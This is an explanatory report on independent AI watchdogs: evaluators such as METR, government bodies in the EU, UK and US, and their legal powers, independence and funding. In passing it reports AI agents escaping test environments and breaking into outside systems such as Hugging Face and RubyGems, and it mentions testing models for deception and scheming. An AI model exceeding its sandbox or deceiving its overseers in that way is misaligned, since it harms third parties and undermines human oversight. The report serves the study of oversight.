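# Independent AI watchdogs: what government, industry and civil society oversight bodies need in order to work

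## What an AI watchdog does, and the three kinds that exist

An AI watchdog is a body outside a company's management that examines how the company builds and uses AI and reports what it finds. A few watchdogs can fine a company or order it to change its practices, but most can only examine and report, and some have very little access. They mainly examine the frontier AI companies, the small group of developers (including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) that make the most capable general-purpose models. Most of the specialist watchdogs date from 2023 or later, and there is still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026).

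Companies already publish safety policies, risk reports and "system cards", which describe how a new model behaved in testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gave several reasons why outsiders cannot rely on these documents alone. Some details should stay secret because they would help someone break a model's safeguards. Others mean little to a reader without specialist training. Companies may also run models internally that nobody outside can try. The company that wants to release a model on schedule also decides whether it is safe enough, which puts pressure on its safety staff to test less or sign off early. Readers cannot tell from the finished document whether anyone softened a bad result.

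Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in that conclusion. But the companies make the point about secrecy too. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because malicious actors could use some of it and some of it is commercially sensitive.

METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, showed what an expert second reader adds when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. One section of the report covered the risks of automated R&D, meaning AI systems doing the work of AI research. METR judged that the section's argument did not adequately support its conclusion. The argument relied partly on a survey of model use, and METR thought the survey showed little about the overall level of risk, given its sample size and how it framed its questions.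 The conclusion could still be true, but few lay readers could have worked out for themselves that it lacked adequate support.

### Five different jobs

The most familiar job is testing models. An evaluation, in the usual sense, is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do: whether it can break into a computer network, say, or whether it deceives its user when deception would help it finish a task. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for measuring companies as well.)

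An audit uses non-public information to assess a company's claims and practices against a stated standard. The auditor might check how much computing power went into training a model, or whether the company followed its own safety policy before a release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because even a good test of one model can miss a lot. Thieves can steal a model that passed every test, and a model that is never released to the public can still do damage inside the company.

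Incident investigators try to establish what happened and why after something has gone wrong. METR did this in August 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much more outside work should look like open-ended investigation. She says companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for an auditor or anyone else to verify or refute. If she is right that the field lacks evidence and that outsiders should go in and produce it, much of what people now call auditing is premature.

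Enforcing rules means ordering changes or imposing penalties, which generally only a government can do. Anyone can inform the public, for example by publishing ratings, explaining technical findings or testifying to legislators. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, according to METR's *Updates*.

These jobs are easy to confuse, and companies benefit when people confuse them. For example, two weeks of model testing by an outside group doesn't show whether the company protects the model from theft or keeps its safety promises.

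### From evidence to response

Whichever job a watchdog does, it has to get through four steps before its work makes any difference:

- See the evidence: the models, documents and people that bear on the question.
- Judge the evidence competently.
- Say what it found, to someone outside the company.
- Cause a response, whether the company fixes the problem, a regulator steps in or customers go elsewhere.

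A failure at any step wastes most of the effort spent on the others. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared auditing arrangements in nine industry settings, including aviation safety and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, and described auditors by their independence, resources, competence and access. Those four qualities cover the steps of seeing and judging, but the paper left out publication and enforcement for brevity. The comparison is a guide to what auditors need, but it did not measure how well each arrangement worked.

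A university group with excellent researchers but no access beyond the public product cannot see enough. It may find real faults in a chatbot, but it cannot learn what the company's internal tests showed or how staff handled the results. A consultant with full access and a strict confidentiality agreement cannot tell the public what they find. The consultant can try to persuade managers in private, which sometimes works, but if the managers do nothing, nobody else knows there was a problem to act on.

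Many people took METR's early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for audits. METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement that was online by the end of May 2024: "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." It described the work as informal pilots and research collaborations. METR did not have the access it needed for a proper evaluation. In OpenAI's case, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further, which can bring out hidden abilities) and never had the version that OpenAI released. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything, so METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. There was also no formal expectation that the results would affect a decision to release. METR could offer only competent judgement, and it had too little access to the models to apply that judgement properly.

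A watchdog may also be free to publish only part of what it finds. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a wide range of internal data and could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers were told what kind of material was missing, but had to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

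A watchdog must also survive displeasing those it examines. A company can decline to renew an evaluator's access, and a government can cut a budget or dismiss a director. It is hard to tell whether a watchdog can deliver bad news until it has some to deliver. Some disagreement does get published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That disagreement was fairly mild, and a finding that a company should halt a profitable release would be a much harder test.

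### Government, industry and independent bodies

The EU AI Office is one of the three government bodies that come up most often. It is part of the European Commission and oversees general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand information and impose fines. The office gets some of its expertise from METR, which has a technical assistance contract to help it with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

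The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that studies advanced AI and tests models, often before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities since it began in November 2023, but notes that it has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow.

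Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It too tests models that companies share voluntarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November 2026, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

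Such testing can be useful even when the tester has no legal power. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which the British and American bodies found safety problems before a release and the developers then fixed them. But these fixes were voluntary, and the bodies could not have required them.

Industry bodies are either company safety boards or industry associations. Company safety boards are committees or trusts that are part of a company's structure but separate from its day-to-day management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety decisions about its models. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and choose members of its board. Such boards can in principle see almost anything, but it is unclear whether they would use what they saw against the company's commercial plans. The Frontier Model Forum is an association that Anthropic,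 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It develops shared safety practices and helps its members exchange information about threats. It is a watchdog only in a loose sense, because it mainly helps its members cooperate rather than inspecting them.

Independent watchdogs are the most varied of the three kinds. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) grew out of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center and became a separate organisation in December 2023. Donations pay for nearly all its work. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

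METR's role has widened a great deal since the 2024 statement. In its November progress report, METR (2025) announced that it would regularly assess whether the frontier industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control of its AI systems. It ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the public report. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access close to an employee's. METR can now see and say far more than it could before, but it has not become an auditor with authority over anyone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

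Apollo Research, a London group founded in 2023, specialises in testing models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. Campaign and rating groups work mostly from public material. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, grades companies' safety practices in its AI Safety Index, and SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how they manage risk. These groups can criticise companies freely because they have no access to lose, but they rarely see anything a company would prefer to hide.

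Commercial auditors fall between industry and independent watchdogs. Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic uses as an evaluator, has its own staff and management and a reputation to protect. Demand for such firms is likely to grow, since companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. But a company that picks its auditor can pick another next year, and Stein and colleagues list leniency in the hope of re-selection as the typical weakness of auditors chosen this way. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. That is too strong, given the government testing and METR's donor-funded work, though even METR needs a company's permission to get inside it.

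### Independence on paper and in practice

Formal independence is set out in law, statutes or contracts, which determine who appoints the head, who pays and who may block a report. Actual independence is how far a body reaches and voices its own conclusions in practice. The written terms don't settle how independent a body is in practice, since in METR's work in 2026 actual independence was sometimes greater than formal independence and sometimes less.

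Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which left METR almost no independence on paper. Yet Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's pre-publication check. The written terms of METR's pilot with four companies protected its independence much better, but METR described holding back. It let companies drop out silently before they approved the release of their information, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR attributed some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

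Dropping a weak claim is ordinary care, and an organisation that had lost its independence would probably not have volunteered the list. But outsiders cannot measure how much the wish to stay on good terms affected the harder decisions. Similarly, when a veto goes unused, they cannot see what the reviewers may have left out to avoid it.

Capture happens when an overseer drifts towards serving those it oversees. Bribery can cause it, but so can friendship. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends, and then find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." These are opinions from experienced people, not measurements.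 Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. He is probably right on both counts, so the closeness an evaluator needs to understand a company also makes the company harder to criticise.

A government watchdog can become too close to the politicians who oversee it, as well as to industry. CAISI is formally still an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former government officials, speaking anonymously, said its officials had recently been asked to answer informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Some critics fear that the centre's findings could now be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

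## Legal powers: what a watchdog can demand and order

A watchdog's legal powers matter most when a company disagrees with it, because the outcome then depends on what the watchdog can demand and order. A company that agrees will share the necessary information and fix any problems the watchdog finds without being forced to. The table lists seven powers, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Power | What a company can do if the watchdog lacks it |
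| --- | --- |
| Ask for information | Deal only with outsiders it likes, and leave everyone else's questions unanswered |
| Compel documents | Hand over a flattering selection, or nothing, without risking a penalty |
| Compel access to a model | Send its own test results instead, or offer only the public version with every safeguard switched on |
| Inspect premises | Choose which records and which employees the watchdog gets to see |
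| Order corrections | Accept the criticism politely and change nothing |
| Restrict or withdraw a product | Keep selling the model while the argument about corrections drags on |
| Fine | Ignore the other demands, at no cost beyond bad publicity |

The ranking is rough because a fine can hurt a company less than having to withdraw a product for a few months. The threat of a fine also gives a company a reason to obey the weaker demands. For a regulator to use its powers, the law must also impose duties on companies. If no law requires companies to assess the risks of their models, a regulator that finds a company never did so has no violation to act on.

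The EU has most of these powers over the companies that make general-purpose models, while the US federal government has so far relied mainly on companies cooperating voluntarily.

### The EU's powers, article by article

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "providers" of general-purpose models, which are mostly the companies that develop them. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024), the Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Companies can contest the classification, and the paper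 warns that rich ones may do so to delay the heavier duties.

These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could only engage with companies informally until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers, all backed by fines.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may start by requesting the documentation that the Act obliges a company to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can therefore be fined for a misleading answer even if its model turns out to be harmless. The company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send.

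Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified in July how much access the Commission can demand. It may ask for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The company may not impose limits that materially interfere with the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is useful because a company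 that can watch a test learns what the regulator suspects and could prepare the model for the next one.

None of the three enforcement articles (Articles 91 to 93) lets officials enter a company's offices or question its staff. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers the largest online platforms, by contrast includes a power to inspect premises. Officials cannot learn from even deep access to a model how managers respond to a worried engineer, or whether staff follow the written safety procedure, so they have to rely on documents and whatever employees volunteer.

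Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a company comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act lets the Commission fine a company that fails to comply with a request. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so it must do a lot of technical work first.

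The Commission can also settle a case. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which the company offers commitments. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, where companies change their behaviour without the Commission formally finding that they broke the law. A settlement may fix a problem faster than years of litigation would, but outsiders may never learn how serious the problem was.

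In an emergency, where serious damage to health, safety or other public interests looks likely, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, which means that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million, which includes the largest developers. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts it at more than €9 billion, but 3% of a year's turnover is only about eleven days of sales. A company that expected to lose more than that by delaying a release might risk the fine, in which case the power to restrict the model would be the real deterrent.

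The procedure also protects companies. A company has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents behind them, with other firms' business secrets removed.

The EU's main weakness is probably a shortage of staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers began. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends increasing the number of people supervising general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. Because an order to reduce systemic risk depends on an evaluation, a shortage of evaluators limits how many such orders the Commission can issue.

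### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act does not require companies to hire outside evaluators. Companies commit to that by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document they can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta was the most prominent large developer that had not signed when Christoph was writing in May 2026.

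Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, signatories agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. A company can skip the external evaluation only if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early enough and found no suitable evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. After release, signatories agree to give a suitable number of external evaluators free access to the model.

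The exception for a failed search is understandable, because few organisations can do this work. But the company runs the search and judges who is qualified, so it could claim the exception after a half-hearted search. The AI Office can use an Article 91 request to ask how the company searched, and external evaluation was one of the subjects of its first requests.

The Code has some force even though signing is optional. The Commission can't fine a company simply for breaking the Code, but a signatory that ignores it loses its easiest way of proving that it obeys the Act. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, according to Christoph, and have to explain in more detail how they comply with the Act.

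### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 providers, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The requests covered protection against security threats, independent external testing and monitoring after release.

Its first big case followed disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. The Commission wanted more detail about the break-ins, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

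Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not so far found that either company broke the law.

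The main legal dispute is over the AI Act's exclusion of research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power to act on them. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around when a product goes on sale, and that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can act against an unreleased model.

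The Commission says the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. On that view, a company can breach it long before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also thinks Brussels has the powers it needs, but wants the AI Office to have more money, expertise and political backing.

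The Act's wording leaves room for both sides. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real systems, but that phrase appears to refer to planned trials, and nobody planned these break-ins. The Commission's implementing regulation lets it keep a model off the market, so the Commission evidently expects to act before some releases. However, Novelli and colleagues note that acts of this kind apply EU law without altering it, so the regulation doesn't settle the question. The companies' argument looks strongest for a model they never offered in Europe in any form, and weaker for one close to a product already on sale there. Judges will have to decide if the case goes far enough.

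If the lawyers who favour a broad research exemption are right, the EU's strongest powers begin only at release, and a company could run a risky model in its own laboratory indefinitely without facing them. AI companies often use their most capable models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered suffered the same intrusion whether or not the models were on sale.

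The Commission might win and still achieve little if it can only restrict a product. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that companies "can say they have addressed the issues", or that they have shut the model down and switched to another. He would like regulators to say which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the company has solved its safety problems.

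The EU's experience so far also shows that a legal duty to report doesn't guarantee that companies will do so. In May 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The AI Act required OpenAI to submit a report about the incident, but it failed to do so, which Brussels has acknowledged, according to Soares. The duty to report already existed in May, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

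Penalties are likely to be slow. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X, within months of the main rules taking effect in August 2023. None of the early cases led to a fine within a year, and the first fine, €120 million against X, came only in December 2025. Christoph thinks the early cases still had an effect, because platforms that might have treated the rules as a formality saw that the Commission would investigate.

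### The voluntary route in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a process for the federal government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Companies decide whether to take part. The order creates no licence, so officials cannot block a model's release, even if they object to the model or have not examined it. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", the White House wrote in a statement quoted in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). It argued that broader oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

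The order mainly addresses national security, especially what models can do in cyberattacks. It provides for a classified process to measure these abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify for review. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, complained that the order gives no clear guidance on how the government would deal with a threat it found, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Officials could presumably warn the company, protect their own networks or try persuasion, which may work well on a company that wants government contracts. But the order lets the company decide whether to release the model.

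In August the administration agreed on the details with leading developers and decided not to publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of them, based on sources and press reports. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed (their developers don't release the weights), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined the last two terms. Companies are supposed to submit models when they are nearly finished, and would have to limit their own employees' access during the review. That would be unusually strict for a voluntary scheme, and it would cover the internal use of unreleased models, which many other proposals overlook.

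Critics on both sides of the regulation debate objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger rules, said a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both can be right, because a company may find it hard to refuse a request from the security services even when the law allows it to, and the public cannot check what the company agreed to.

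### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is broader than the June order, because it covers how companies control their models in general. The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for all AI. Trump signed the two-page document with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which later government statements list under SpaceX. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the text closely. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

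- Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team with the authority to check that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator, which makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
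- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on boards is weaker: the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

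This is fairly concrete for a voluntary document, since anyone will be able to check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But the accord sets no deadline for finishing an audit and provides no penalty or enforcer. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

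The deadlines are in a slightly awkward order, because companies must hire an auditor a month before their minimum standards have to exist. Companies also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if its standards are weak. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which would help if those standards turn out to be demanding and public.

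A broken promise could still have legal consequences. American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers, so a firm that falsely claimed to have had an independent audit would risk legal action. This discourages companies from lying about their audits, but it doesn't require them to have good ones.

### State law in California and New York

The states have gone further than the federal government, mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish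 a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The largest developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The EU's position on assessing risk from internal use is in dispute. California's attorney general enforces the state's law and can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law protects certain employees who report dangers.

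Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The act resembles SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The act sets up an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports. The attorney general can sue developers that fail to report or make false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

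Both laws are useful mainly because they let a state enforce a company's own promises. A company can quietly drop a safety procedure under the White House accord, but under California's law a large developer breaks the law if it drops a procedure in its published framework without changing the framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. Neither law makes a company hire an auditor, and neither lets state officials demand access to a model or block its release. The penalties are also very small for such companies. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for California's heaviest duties, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. The EU's maximum penalty would be at least fifteen times as high.

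Federal preemption, in which national law overrides state law, could remove even these duties. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to agree. The National Policy Framework for AI (White House, 2026), which was still a proposal in July 2026, urges Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers unduly burdensome.

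### Is asking enough?

Speed is a good reason to start with voluntary arrangements. The accord's first deadlines fall three months after its signing, while the EU could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years after passing it. This comparison somewhat overstates the accord's speed, since hiring an auditor is much easier than completing an audit. Voluntary schemes are also easier to change. If evaluators realise that they need a new kind of evidence, they can ask for it without first finding a legal basis.

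Cooperation may also reveal things that compulsion doesn't. An engineer can speak more freely to a visitor who has no power to fine the company, whereas a formal investigation tends to bring in lawyers who answer only the question asked. The British and American testing bodies have already prompted fixes this way. A light process also costs less, which matters most to small developers. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the June order "a step in the right direction" and praised it for being voluntary.

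A company that cooperates voluntarily can stop, and it has most reason to do so when the watchdog is about to find something serious. Suppose testers discover a dangerous ability a week before a major launch. If the company has no duty to let them continue, it can end the test and truthfully say that it has worked with outside evaluators. Testers who expect this may be lenient with the company from the start.

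Voluntary schemes can also harm companies. Londoño worried that the discretion given to the director of the National Security Agency could let the government "weaponize" the June order against firms it is fighting, such as Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract. A company that gives in to informal pressure has no decision to appeal, whereas an EU official who demands documents must give a legal basis and a deadline, and the company can challenge a fine in court.

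The EU has not yet shown that its powers change what companies do, but they have allowed it to demand more information than companies volunteered. The AI Office decided that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic offered were not enough and demanded more, backed by possible fines. A voluntary body could only have accepted the first set or asked again. The Act also leaves room for cooperation by allowing a structured dialogue before each formal step. Companies probably take that dialogue more seriously because they know what can follow it.

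Some members of Congress want AI oversight to have a firmer legal basis in the United States as well. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

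## Appointment, removal and budget: protecting a public watchdog from politicians

An agency with strong legal powers still achieves little if the politicians above it don't want it to use them. A government can usually quieten its own watchdog without repealing a law, by appointing a compliant head, dismissing one who causes trouble, cutting the budget or giving the work to a different office. None of these powers is improper in itself, since somebody has to appoint the head and set the budget. A watchdog's protection depends on how many other people must agree before a politician can use them.

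Politicians can influence a watchdog most directly by threatening its head's job. An official who serves "at will" can be removed for any reason, including publishing an unwelcome report. "For cause" protection limits removal to grounds listed in law, such as neglect of duty, and a court can check whether the grounds were real. "It's hard to keep someone honest when that someone can fire you," Michael Gilbert, a law professor at the University of Virginia, told the university's Karsh Institute. His colleague Daniel Gingerich recommended limiting political appointments and setting terms that do not match the electoral calendar. A head whose term runs past the next election has less reason to please the current government.

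Politicians can also put pressure on a watchdog more slowly, through its budget and staff. A watchdog that must ask for its budget every year has to consider each time whom it has annoyed, and a budget fixed for several years eases that worry. If a ministry hires and promotes the inspectors, their careers depend on the ministry even if they are legally independent. A watchdog is also better protected if a legislature creates it by statute, because only the legislature can then abolish it. A minister who creates a unit by announcement can close it, rename it or change its mission in the same way.

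### The American centre since 2023

The US centre for testing AI models shows how much a government can do with these powers. The Commerce Department founded it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), without a statute of its own. President Biden had just signed an executive order that asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models and report on those with potential military uses. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

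In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described this as a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. But the centre kept testing models, and the new name may have helped it survive under an administration that disliked the old one.

Its leadership was less stable. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but he was out within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said only that the department had picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still completing the hiring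 formalities. Under either account, nobody needed to show cause to remove him.

On 5 May, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the centre's agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Six days later, the Commerce Department's page about the agreements was gone, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* cited a person familiar with the matter, who said officials had told the centre to take the announcement down while the White House worked on its AI order. The order Trump signed on 2 June gave the centre no role and assigned the design of the tests to the Treasury and two security agencies.

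Officials also told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal named the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of these officials and reported that some people in the administration thought the June order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. On 26 June a Republican senator, Ted Budd, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, asking them to let the centre continue its work and publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd pointed out that the centre's published tests had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Even a government wary of regulation might want a public testing body for that reason.

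Fall resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had still not done so in November, when the head of NIST was also acting director. In September Trump ordered the executive branch to use the term "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) explains, and the centre became CAISSI, its second new name in under two years.

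Several of these details come from anonymous sources, and they describe officials sidelining the centre rather than changing its test results. There is a reasonable case for part of what the administration did, because the National Security Agency knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does, and some findings about a model's hacking abilities would help attackers. Budd accepted both points but wanted the two bodies to work together. Still, in about three months the centre lost two directors, its ability to speak publicly and a place in the government's main testing programme, and the administration needed no vote in Congress to do this.

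### Inside a British ministry and the European Commission

British ministers have much the same power over the UK AI Security Institute. It belongs to a government department, which employs its staff and decides its budget. The government also renamed it, from "Safety" to "Security", in February 2025 without legislation. The British institute is better off than the American centre mainly because ministers have chosen to support it and give it far more money, and a later government could reverse that choice just as quickly.

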